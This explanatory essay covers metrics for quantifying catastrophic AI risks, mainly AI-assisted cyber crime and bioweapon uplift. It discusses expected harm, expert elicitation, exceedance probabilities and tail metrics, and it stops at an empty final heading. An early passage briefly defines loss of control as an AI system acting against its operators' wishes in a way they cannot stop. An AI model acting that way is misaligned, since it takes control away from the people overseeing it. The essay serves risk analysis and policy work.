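# Choosing risk metrics for catastrophic risks and misuse of AI

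## What a risk metric is and the choices inside it

A risk metric is the quantity in which someone expresses a risk, such as expected deaths per year or the probability of losing more than a billion dollars within ten years. A risk estimate is the value an analyst obtains for that quantity. Engineers and insurers have used risk metrics for decades. The people who build, regulate and insure advanced AI systems now borrow these metrics, often calling them all just "risk".

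They borrow them mainly for catastrophic risks, which are risks of harm on a very large scale. The threshold varies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the term for harm such as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the political order, while each law or company policy sets its own minimum in deaths or money. In an AI-assisted cyber attack, people use a model to find weaknesses in software and break into the systems that run on it. With biological and chemical weapons, the fear is that a model helps someone make and release an agent when they would otherwise have failed or taken far longer. Both are forms of misuse, meaning harm that people cause deliberately by using an AI system. Automated AI research causes harm less directly. If AI systems take over the work of designing their successors, abilities may grow faster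 than anyone can test or safeguard them. Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, and it may happen suddenly or gradually.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it appointed a committee to define "risk". After four years the committee gave up and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it (Kaplan, 1997, *The Words of Risk Analysis*). A later committee accepted seven wordings of the concept and listed metrics separately, warning that none of the metrics is risk itself (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018, *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*). Its examples include the expected number of deaths in a year and the expected number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. If a factory doubles its workforce without changing the work, the first figure doubles and the second stays the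 same. Whether the factory has become more dangerous therefore depends on whether one is concerned with total deaths or with the risk to each worker.

The most useful definition for AI is an older one. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set:

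$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N.$$

Take a fictitious AI model, Heron, with three invented scenarios.

| Scenario | Probability in one year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use Heron to disable a hospital network | 1 in 20 | 2 |
| A group uses Heron to prepare a chemical attack | 1 in 1,000 | 200 |
| A group uses Heron to create and release a pathogen | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

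An analyst can summarize this table in several ways. The probability of any deaths is about one in twenty, the probability of at least 100 deaths is about one in a thousand, and the expected number of deaths is 1.3 a year, of which the pathogen accounts for 1.0. All three figures are correct, but a reader can't work out the other two from any one of them.

Kaplan and Garrick disliked reducing risk to a single number. They preferred to call risk "probability and consequence" rather than probability times consequence, because multiplication can make a rare disaster equal to a frequent mishap. They admitted that two full descriptions of risk often cannot be ranked, since one design may be worse for small accidents and the other for large ones. Anyone who has to rank them needs a single figure, which leaves out some of the information in the full descriptions.

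### Harm to the public, or uncertainty about an organisation's aims

Two international standards define risk differently. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, wrote Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), for people who draft product safety standards. It defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity ...", where harm covers injury to people's health and damage to property or the environment. ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), addresses risks that organisations face and defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which may be good or bad.

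Suppose Heron's developer is deciding whether to delay its release. Under ISO 31000, the chances of losing customers to a rival and of selling more than planned are both risks. Deaths among strangers also count if public safety is one of the company's objectives or if lawsuits would hurt the company. Under Guide 51, those deaths count regardless of the company's objectives, and sales do not count.

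*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues for Guide 51 because the harm from advanced AI reaches far beyond the developer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes the stages of its process from ISO 31000 but gives Guide 51 priority on content. The European Union's AI Act defines risk in almost the same words as Guide 51 (European Commission, *Article 3*). The Commission's Joint Research Centre has objected that existing AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations, whereas the Act requires protection for individuals.

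ISO 31000's inclusion of gains still has some merit, because gains matter to any real decision. Kaplan and Garrick themselves held that no risk is acceptable except in return for benefits. But a regulator can weigh benefits against harm only if it receives a separate figure for each. A single figure that has already offset lives lost against revenue doesn't allow this.

Readers of AI policy may misread Guide 51's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", because "misuse" in debates about AI usually means deliberate misuse. In Guide 51, the term covers any use the supplier did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour, including that of children and the elderly, even if nobody intends harm.

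### Hazard and risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. They wrote risk as hazard divided by safeguards. The fraction is not suitable for calculation, but it expresses their point that more safeguards shrink a risk without ever bringing it to zero.

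For weapons risks, Chin treats a model's relevant abilities as the hazard, the release of an agent as the event, and mass injury and death as the consequence. A test of what a model can do, such as a virology test, therefore measures the hazard. Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates of AI risk largely stop at such tests. They argue that ability scores are inputs to a risk model (an explicit account of the steps from a cause to a harm) and leave out who would attack, whom, and by what route.

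### Six choices behind one sentence

Suppose Heron's developer says, "The risk is one in a thousand." Nobody can agree or disagree with that until they know which harm, time period, unit and baseline the figure refers to, how it combines outcomes, and whether it assumes safeguards.

The choice of which harm to count has the most visible effect on the figure. One in a thousand might be the probability of a single death, of a billion dollars in losses, or of an attempted attack that hurts nobody. Kaplan and Garrick reproduce a table on a 1,000-mile train shipment of spent nuclear fuel. The probability that at least one person receives at least the smallest dose in the table is about 1 in 85,000. The probability that at least a thousand people receive a dose a million times larger is about 1 in 230 million. Either could be reported as "the risk" of the shipment. An event can also cause several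 kinds of damage at once, such as to people, property or reputation, and adding them up requires somebody to decide how much each kind counts relative to the others.

The next choice is the time period. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* explains that the unit of a risk estimate depends on the unit of its probability, which is usually per year. An annual probability of one in a thousand, if constant, grows to about 1% over ten years and 4.9% over fifty. If the one in a thousand already covers ten years, the annual probability is about one in ten thousand. A constant rate is a doubtful assumption for AI, where a developer may replace a model within months.

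The exposure unit is what the risk is counted per, such as a person, a model, a deployment or a request. At ten million requests a day, a risk of one in a thousand per request means 10,000 harmful events daily. Risk per model also adds up as more models are released. If twenty developers each release a model like Heron, and each model has a one in a thousand chance of leading to disaster, the probability that at least one does is about 2%, assuming the models fail independently.

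A risk metric also depends on the baseline. Suppose the yearly probability of a deadly chemical attack is 5 in 1,000 without Heron and 6 in 1,000 with it. The absolute risk is 6 in 1,000, and the marginal risk, the difference Heron makes, is 1 in 1,000. The developer might also mean a relative increase of one thousandth, which would raise the probability from 5 in 1,000 to 5.005 in 1,000.

The figure also depends on how the developer combined the outcomes. It could be the probability of passing some level of harm, such as the 100 deaths in Heron's table, or it could be an expected value. An expected value of 0.001 deaths a year might come from a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one person or a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a million. Either kind of figure may cover a single scenario or the whole list.

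The last choice is whether to measure inherent risk, the risk before safeguards, or residual risk, the risk that remains after them. If Heron's filters cut the probability of an attack a hundredfold, an inherent risk of one in a thousand means a residual risk of one in 100,000. But if one in a thousand is the residual risk, the inherent risk is one in ten, and that is the risk that applies once someone steals the model and removes the filters. ISO notes that controls may not always have the effect people assume.

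A complete version of the announcement, specific enough for someone to dispute, might read: "With its filters in place, and across all its users, Heron raises the probability that chemical or biological attacks kill at least 100 people during 2027 by 0.1 percentage points, compared with not releasing it."

### Numbers, scores and adjectives

Heron's developer gave a number, but risk can also be described in words or scored categories. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* distinguishes quantitative analysis, which produces numerical estimates of how often incidents happen and how severe they are, from qualitative analysis, which relies on description, comparison and engineering judgement. Paté-Cornell writes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that qualitative results are typically adjectives, with a risk described as "small" or as bigger than some other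 risk. Semi-quantitative scales lie between the two and assign scores to categories. Touzet and colleagues cite the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which plots scored categories of likelihood and impact on a grid, or risk matrix. A likelihood score of 4 on such a scale need not mean twice the likelihood of a 2.

OPSS, the British product safety regulator, accepts a probability of harm either as a figure between 0 and 1 or as "high, medium or low". Touzet and colleagues favour numbers but grant that they are not always feasible, partly because the science of measuring AI is immature. Using a word instead of a number avoids false precision, but its meaning still depends on the six choices. For example, "low risk" may mean low per request or low per year.

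A shortage of data does not by itself force anyone to use words instead of numbers. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, the result of repeated trials, from probability, a measure of degree of belief. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. On this view, one can give a probability for something that has never happened. They go further and claim that with insufficient data "there is nothing else one can do" but use probability.

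Aven and colleagues list ways to describe uncertainty other than probability. One of their risk descriptions adds the background knowledge behind a probability and a judgement of how strong that knowledge is. This addition matters a good deal for AI, because a probability of one in a thousand looks the same whether it comes from decades of turbine records or from an afternoon's discussion among five experts.

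### Why AI is hard to measure

Kaplan and Garrick use the example of estimating how often a turbine at a given power plant will shut down unexpectedly. An analyst can draw on general knowledge of the turbine's design and operation, the plant's own record, and the records of similar plants.

All of this evidence is thin for AI. Developers cannot predict a model's behaviour from a blueprint because, as Touzet and colleagues explain, training fits billions or trillions of numerical values to data and nobody designs the parts one by one. No AI-caused catastrophe on the scale Chin describes has happened, so there are none to count, and smaller incidents do not show how often a small harm turns into a large one. Earlier models are a poor guide to later ones. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the pace of change, and note that even a single model's abilities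 depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it.

A reactor has one purpose, but people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, which makes a list of its scenarios unreliable. Ziosi and colleagues say that most organisations do not systematically list the ways others might misuse their systems. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American analysis of nuclear accidents from 1975, had a similar worry that its analysts had not thought of every scenario. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding an "other" category to the list and estimating its probability like that of the rest, based on the evidence that no such scenario had happened yet. They also observed that every alternative, including not building reactors, has unforeseen scenarios.

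The second half of that reply carries over to AI better than the first. Years without an accident are much weaker evidence about a series of models that keeps changing than about a reactor that stays much the same. Testing cannot easily make up the difference. Kaplan points out that if a hundred mice all stay healthy after a dose, we can rule out a common illness but cannot determine the rate of a rare one. The same arithmetic applies to a hundred test runs of an AI model. If the true failure rate is one in a thousand per run, the tester will see no failures about 90% of the time, and if it is one in a million, practically always.

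## Expected harm

Expected harm is the sum, over all outcomes, of the size of each harm times its probability. For the three scenarios in Heron's table, it was 1.3 deaths a year. This is an average over many hypothetical repeats of the same year. An actual year may be very different, and Heron would cause no deaths in about nineteen years out of twenty.

For misuse, analysts rarely begin with a ready list of outcomes and probabilities. It is easier to ask how often people attempt an attack, how often they succeed, and what a success costs. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm along an attack pathway $j$ as

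$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_j \times h_j,$$

where $N_j$ is the number of attempts a year, $P_j$ the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $h_j$ the expected harm per success. A pathway is one kind of attack, such as ransomware against small firms. The harm that AI adds is the total over all pathways with AI, minus the same total without it:

$$\Delta E[H] = \sum_j \left( N_j^{\text{AI}} P_j^{\text{AI}} h_j^{\text{AI}} - N_j^{0} P_j^{0} h_j^{0} \right).$$

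Suppose that without Heron, criminals attempt 1,000 ransomware attacks a year on small firms, 5% succeed, and each success costs $200,000. That is 50 successful attacks and $10 million in losses a year. With Heron, they attempt 1,200 attacks, 8% succeed, and each success costs $250,000, which is 96 successful attacks and $24 million in losses. Heron therefore adds $14 million a year in expected harm through ransomware. If it also adds $3 million a year through phishing, the total added harm is $17 million a year.

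The harm grew 2.4 times, although none of the three factors doubled, because 1.2 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 2.4. Changing one factor at a time accounts for only $10.5 million of the $14 million increase, with $2 million from extra attempts, $6 million from the higher success rate and $2.5 million from costlier successes. The other $3.5 million arises because the increases compound, as when the extra attempts also succeed more often. A tester who looked only at success rates would find $6 million of the increase and miss the other $8 million.

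### Six steps to an estimate

Nobody keeps a register of attempts, success rates and costs with and without a given model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes six steps for estimating them. A larger group, also led by the research organisation SaferAI, then tried the steps on cyber attacks. The details below come from that group's paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

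The analysts first chose nine scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a method. They graded attackers from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states). They selected combinations that were common in the past, realistic, likely to benefit from AI and clearly different from each other.

The second step breaks each scenario into four factors, splitting the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year. It also divides the probability of success into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 attackers' aims, such as getting into a network or moving through it. The risk model includes a stage only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. The probability of success is the product of the stages' probabilities.

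The third step is to estimate the baseline, which is the risk when attackers get no useful help from AI. The group drew on police reports, security vendors and the press, and an outside expert reviewed each scenario. The data are poor because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide breaches to protect their reputation.

The next step uses key risk indicators, which are measurements, such as test scores, that stand in for a quantity in the risk model. The group used two sets of hacking tasks: Cybench, which has 40 competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, which phishing depends on.

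In the fifth step, experts estimate each factor for an attacker whose AI can solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The group approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They covered one scenario, ransomware against small and medium firms. For each factor and difficulty, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed one another's reasoning in a workshop and estimated again. Each expert made about 50 sets of estimates over weeks or months. For the other scenarios, the group prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

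The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values. The values are drawn from one expert at a time because someone who expects many more attackers may also expect higher success rates, and mixing experts would hide that connection.

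The result is a range of values for expected annual harm. Murray and colleagues hope to support claims such as being 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. This describes how sure the experts are about an average, but it is easy to misread as a 90% chance that damage will exceed $1 billion next year. The two claims are nearly equivalent for phishing, where millions of small losses keep each year's total close to the average, but they can differ greatly for a rare attack on a power grid.

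### What the nine cyber scenarios showed

Murray and colleagues ran the simulation for the best AI systems of October 2025 and for a hypothetical system able to solve all the tasks in both sets. The table gives the direction of the change for the 2025 systems.

| Scenario | Attacker level | Expected annual loss, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and fake invoices | 1 | Higher, by the largest factor of the nine |
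| Data theft with purchased passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell | 2 | Higher |
| Flooding a service until it fails | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, small and medium firms | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, large firms | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

The estimates for the hypothetical system were well above the 2025 level. Real models have since come close to that system's performance on Cybench. By July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as an indicator because the best models solved about 93% of it.

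The two decreases are odd, since attackers can always ignore an unhelpful tool. They arose partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools of 2025 would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. They are also partly an artefact of the simulated experts often giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which by itself lowers the mean when the ranges are lopsided. For quantities such as cost, Murray and colleagues used a distribution whose mean is $(a + 4m + b)/6$, where $a$ is the lowest value, $m$ the most likely and $b$ the highest. If an attack most likely costs $2 million but could cost anything from $1 million to $30 million, the mean is $6.5 million. If the top of the range is lowered to $12 million, the mean falls to $3.5 million, even though the most likely cost is still $2 million.

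No single factor drove the increases. The group apportioned them by taking the logarithm of each factor's growth, which turns a product into a sum. In the Heron example, this assigns 21% of the growth to attempts, 54% to success and 25% to cost. A factor that dominated in one of the nine scenarios could be negligible in another, or even reduce the risk. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The reasons given by the simulated experts were that more attempts would attract more police attention and need infrastructure that attackers lack. AI helped most with the attack stages of getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, though this also varied a great deal.

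The disagreement among estimators may be the more useful finding. The nine human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more on harder tasks. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. The researchers also checked whether experts reported more uncertainty when their estimates were far from the others'. On a scale where 1 means they always did, individual scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38.

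The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. For the one scenario that both groups assessed, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times larger. As Murray and colleagues acknowledge, scenarios that rely only on the language model may therefore understate the risk. They also call their figures illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers in decisions, which seems right given that switching between human and simulated experts can change the result by a factor of ten.

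### A dollar figure for one model

Anterola and colleagues estimated the expected harm from one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), in dollars. They wanted a common scale for the thresholds in developers' safety policies, because some thresholds describe a model's abilities and others describe the harm it might cause.

Anterola and colleagues use a baseline of $500 billion of cyber crime damage worldwide per year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who scaled up surveys of British businesses and American individuals and added evidence on security spending. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) recorded $16.6 billion of losses in 2024, from 859,532 complaints. The thirtyfold gap reflects different definitions as well as missing data. The FBI counts only losses that victims report to it, while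 the $500 billion estimate also includes response costs and spending on defence. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure as a lower bound and their baseline as accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

They divided the $500 billion among ten pathways. For password phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. For Mythos Preview, they assumed 20% more attempts and that 12% of the additional attempts succeed, which adds $19.2 billion (16 million × 0.12 × $10,000). Over all ten pathways, a model that anyone can use through an online interface adds $67.9 billion a year.

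This total includes only the added attempts and omits any improvement in the attacks that criminals would have made anyway, although the general formula includes it. If every phisher, old and new, reached the 12% success rate, phishing would add $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. The same correction to the six lower-skill and mid-level pathways brings their increase to about $164 billion. Anterola and colleagues also assume that defenders gain nothing from AI. If AI-assisted defence cancelled half of the added harm from the simpler attacks, the total would drop to about $43 billion.

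Nearly three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from assumptions about phishing and other simple crimes, which have little to do with what sets Mythos Preview apart. In a simulated 32-step break-in at a company, Mythos Preview completed every step in 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10, and no earlier model had done it. Yet the total is still $55.9 billion if GPT-5.5's result is used instead, and $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the break-in.

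Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure factor to compare ways of releasing a model. The factor is 1 for open online access and varies with the attacker's skill.

| Who can use the model | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, who can also copy and alter it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, online | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, online, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
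| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's staff only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

The paper estimates that exposure must fall to 1 / 67.9, or about 1.5%, of open online access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. The figure is about 7% with the low end of the baseline interval and about 0.7% with the high end.

Apart from the world total and the results of the simulated break-in, nearly all the inputs are the paper's own priors, which it repeatedly describes as values chosen to illustrate the method. The ten pathways were fitted to add up to $500 billion, so they can't be used to check that sum, and the paper cites no measurements for the exposure factors. The ratio between two rows of the table is therefore also an assumption. Someone who thinks vetting works ten times less well can replace $0.32 billion with $3.2 billion, which reverses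 the verdict on vetting.

Anterola and colleagues make only one strong claim, that the expected harm from open online access exceeds $1 billion wherever the true baseline lies in its interval. This is probably true, but the threshold is low. One billion dollars is 0.2% of the baseline, so any popular tool that raised cyber crime by that percentage would also exceed the threshold. The researchers propose stronger safeguards once a model shows that it can complete the simulated break-in at all, regardless of the dollar figures.

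### A yearly total against a single incident

The $1 billion figure comes from SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and refers to the damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is an annual total. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the legal figure only as a reference for scale, but a reader who sees the two numbers side by side may easily conclude that the model breaches the law's definition 68 times over.

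Comparing a model's expected annual harm with the legal figure of $1 billion for a single incident can mislead in both directions. Suppose one model enables nearly seven million frauds of $10,000 each in a year. The harm totals $67.9 billion, but no single fraud comes close to the legal figure. Suppose another model creates a 1% chance each year of a single attack that costs $10 billion. Its expected harm is $100 million a year, a tenth of the legal figure, although the attack itself would be ten times that figure. A regulator who relied on this comparison would restrict the first model and allow the second, even though the second is the kind the law is meant to address.

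### Why biology produced no number

Anterola and colleagues applied the same steps to biological attacks, measuring harm in casualties, but stopped before they reached a figure. For cyber crime, there is some evidence on each factor, such as complaints, breach reports and simulated break-ins. For sophisticated biological attacks, the number of attempts per year is close to zero, nobody has observed a complete attack succeed, and the number of casualties is hypothetical, so experts can refine their guesses but have no outcomes to check them against.

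It also matters which stages the existing tests cover. If an attack has four stages, planning, acquisition, production and release, with success probabilities of 50%, 2%, 10% and 5%, its overall chance of success is one in 20,000. If Heron made planning certain to succeed, that chance would rise only to one in 10,000, but if it raised acquisition from 2% to 20%, the chance would rise to one in 2,000. The published tests mostly measure knowledge and design, where models already do well, and measure little of the ability to obtain materials or do hands-on work. A model with a top score on them may therefore raise the overall chance of success very little.

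That reasoning can also make people complacent. Anterola and colleagues point out that attackers may have several routes through a stage. If three independent routes each work 5% of the time, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%. An analyst who entered 5% for the stage would understate the risk almost threefold. Laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design may also be turning physical obstacles into information problems, which language models are better at solving.

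Anthropic's trials, in which people draft plans with and without a model, come closest to covering the whole chain. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and those with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise. Even a reliable ratio could not go directly into the formula, because a plan that scores twice as high is not twice as likely to work. The formula still requires expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage, made against an explicit baseline and in a form that several developers accept.

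Anterola and colleagues dropped expected harm as a metric for automated AI research and measured the speed of AI progress instead. Automated AI research has no precedent, so they had no pathways to model.

### The case for a common unit

The best reason to use expected harm as the standard metric despite these results is that expected values add up. If Heron adds $14 million in expected losses through ransomware and $3 million through phishing, it adds $17 million in total, even if the same gangs are behind both. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values whether or not the parts are independent. Probabilities of disaster don't add up so simply. We can add expected losses as long as nobody counts a loss twice, which takes some care when criminals use phished passwords to launch ransomware.

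Developers can also use expected harm to compare safeguards. If identity checks would cut Heron's added harm from $17 million to $5 million a year, and a filter would cut it to $9 million at the same cost, the checks are the better purchase. Murray and colleagues argue that developers who only test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can't make this comparison, because they never measure the risk that a safeguard is meant to reduce. In principle, a regulator could compare cyber crime, biological attacks and even risks outside AI in the same way.

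Numerical forecasts also have a scientific advantage because they are easier to test. Murray and colleagues note that a forecast of a "significant" increase in damage is hard to refute, whereas a forecast of a tenfold increase can turn out to be wrong. Experts can also use published numbers to find the exact factor on which they disagree.

The method for estimating expected harm is still unsettled. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to model risk with "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what those are. The case for expected harm also depends on whether people can multiply the probabilities of the steps in an attack, add up different kinds of harm and estimate a mean.

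### Multiplying steps that depend on each other

An analyst can multiply the probabilities of steps that depend on each other, provided that each probability is conditional on success in the steps before it. Critics sometimes object that multiplying assumes the steps are independent, but that is true only if the analyst uses an overall average for each step instead.

Suppose an attack has three steps and a tenth of the attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers pass each step 90% of the time, and the rest pass each step 10% of the time. The average pass rate for any one step is 18%, and multiplying that average across the three steps gives $0.18^3$, or about 0.6%. The true success rate is 7.4%, more than twelve times higher, because skilled attackers make up half of those who pass the first step and tend to pass the other steps too. The correct factors to multiply are the pass rates among attackers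 who reach each step, which are 18%, 50% and 82%.

Murray and colleagues ask experts for conditional probabilities, which are demanding to estimate. An attacker may need to move through a network several times in one attack, and the experts must combine all those attempts in their heads. Jackson and colleagues add that simpler risk models often treat factors as independent, and that the networks of conditional probabilities that avoid this assumption are hard to build on a large scale.

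The calibration by Anterola and colleagues shows how large the error could be. They use a 60% success probability for break-ins at large companies, taken from the simulated break-in. When they instead multiply probabilities for the separate steps, mostly borrowed from the ransomware scenario of Murray and colleagues, they get 8.4%. They leave this sevenfold gap as an open question. The 8.4% is also far below the 50% success rate they assume for the same attacks without AI, so at least one of these numbers must be badly wrong or measure something else.

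The factors in the main formula can depend on each other. If a better tool leads attackers to choose richer victims, success rates and costs change together. Attackers also adapt to safeguards.

### Adding dollars and deaths

Murray and colleagues express all cyber harm in dollars, though they acknowledge that an attack on infrastructure can kill people. Anterola and colleagues measure harm from cyber crime in dollars and biological harm in casualties. They could have converted casualties to dollars using the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, but they preferred to avoid a disputed number. Without a conversion, the same formula gives results in different units for the two domains, so nobody can say which risk is larger.

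When deaths are converted to dollars, the ranking of two risks may depend on the conversion rate. The two weapons scenarios in Heron's table come to 1.2 expected deaths a year. If neither attack would happen without Heron, these deaths amount to $12 million at $10 million per life, which is less than the $14 million that Heron adds through ransomware. At $13 million per life, they amount to $15.6 million, which is more. A regulator who ranks the two risks has to choose a rate, and that choice is a value judgement that more data won't settle.

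Even within one currency, the total depends on what people include. The $500 billion baseline counts spending on defence as harm, so a company that buys better protection increases the total at first. It also treats a million people who lose $1,000 each as equal to one hospital system that loses $1 billion. That may be acceptable to an insurer, but probably not to a government that worries about hospitals closing.

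These objections matter much less when someone compares two safeguards against the same kind of attack, because the harms are alike and an error in the cost per victim affects both sides of the comparison equally.

### Estimating the mean

Expected harm is useful only if the mean exists and somebody can estimate it. Some heavy-tailed distributions have no finite mean. Murray and colleagues gave each quantity a distribution with an upper limit, so the means in their model are finite whether or not the mean of actual cyber losses is.

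Expected harm is hard to estimate in practice. One research group suspects that the damage per attack has a fat tail, meaning that rare, enormous losses make up much of the average. Experts who give a best guess and a plausible range are unlikely to account for such losses properly, and the group suggests modelling them separately in future. In the human experts' results for ransomware, more than three quarters of the simulated values were below the mean, which a minority of very high values pulled up. A few pessimistic estimates may largely determine such a mean, and leaving them out could cut it by half or more.

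Experience can correct such errors for frequent crimes, but not for rare disasters. If a model's release was expected to double phishing losses and they stay flat for two years, the estimate was wrong. The pathogen scenario accounts for 1.0 of Heron's 1.3 expected deaths a year, based on an estimated probability of one in a million. If the true probability were one in 100,000, the total would be 10.3 deaths a year. Thirty years without an attack would be almost certain at either probability, so such a record would barely help to show which is right.

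## The chance of passing a harm level, and the size of the tail

Heron's expected toll of 1.3 deaths a year is of little use to an emergency planner, who would rather know the chance of at least 100 deaths in a year. This is an exceedance probability, the chance that harm reaches or passes a stated size in a stated period. For a yearly loss $L$ and a level $x$, it is $P(L \ge x)$.

An exceedance curve gives this probability for every level. Leaving aside years with two attacks, Heron's curve has three steps. It stands at 5.1% for one or two deaths, at about 0.1% for anything from 3 to 200, and at one in a million from there up to a million deaths. The area under the curve equals the expected harm:

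$$E[L] = \int_0^\infty P(L \ge x)\,dx.$$

For Heron, the area is 2 × 0.051 + 198 × 0.001 + 999,800 × 0.000001, or about 0.1 + 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.3. The lowest step accounts for more than three quarters of this area but would be invisible on an ordinary graph, so analysts usually draw these curves on logarithmic axes.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Two metrics from finance reduce the curve to a single figure. To find the value at risk, the analyst fixes a small probability and reads off the loss that goes with it. At a confidence level $q$, such as 99%, it is the smallest loss that harm exceeds with a probability of at most $1-q$:

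$$\text{VaR}_q = \min\{x : P(L > x) \le 1 - q\}.$$

Expected shortfall is the mean loss in the worst outcomes, those that make up the last $1-q$ of the probability:

$$\text{ES}_q = \frac{1}{1-q}\int_q^1 \text{VaR}_u\,du.$$

Of two invented AI systems, system A has a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing 100 people, and system B has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of killing 10 million. If we sort ten million years of each from mildest to worst, the worst 1% is 100,000 years. System A kills 100 people in each of a million years, which include all of the worst 100,000, so its value at risk and expected shortfall are both 100. System B kills people in only ten years. The year at the edge of its worst 1% has no deaths, so its value at risk is zero. The ten disasters kill 100 million people in total, which averaged over the worst 100,000 years gives an expected shortfall of 1,000.

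| Metric (per year) | System A | System B | Looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Chance of at least 50 deaths | 0.1 | 0.000001 | A |
| Chance of at least 1,000 deaths | 0 | 0.000001 | B |
| Value at risk, 99% | 100 | 0 | A |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | 100 | 1,000 | B |

The two systems are the same in every row. Which one looks worse depends on the metric, and with exceedance probability, changing the harm level is enough to reverse the ranking. Expected shortfall also depends heavily on the confidence level. At 90% it is 100 deaths for both systems, while at 99.9% it is 100 for A and 10,000 for B. B's value at risk is still zero at 99.9999%, so a developer could truthfully report zero value at risk, at what sounds like an extremely strict confidence level, for a system that might kill 10 million people.

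Value at risk has another defect that matters when a regulator approves models one at a time. Suppose each of two models has an independent 0.8% yearly chance of killing 1,000 people. Each has a 99% value at risk of zero, so each passes a test of "no deaths at 99%". But the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is about 1.6%, so the pair has a value at risk of 1,000 and fails the test. With expected shortfall, the combined figure for any set of risks never exceeds the sum of the separate ones. In this example, it is 800 for each model and about 1,006 for the pair.

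This seems to favor expected shortfall over the other metrics, but estimating it requires the most knowledge. An analyst can find the chance of at least 50 deaths from B without knowing whether B would kill 10 million people or 100 million, but the expected shortfall would be ten times larger in the second case.

### The levels in law and company policy

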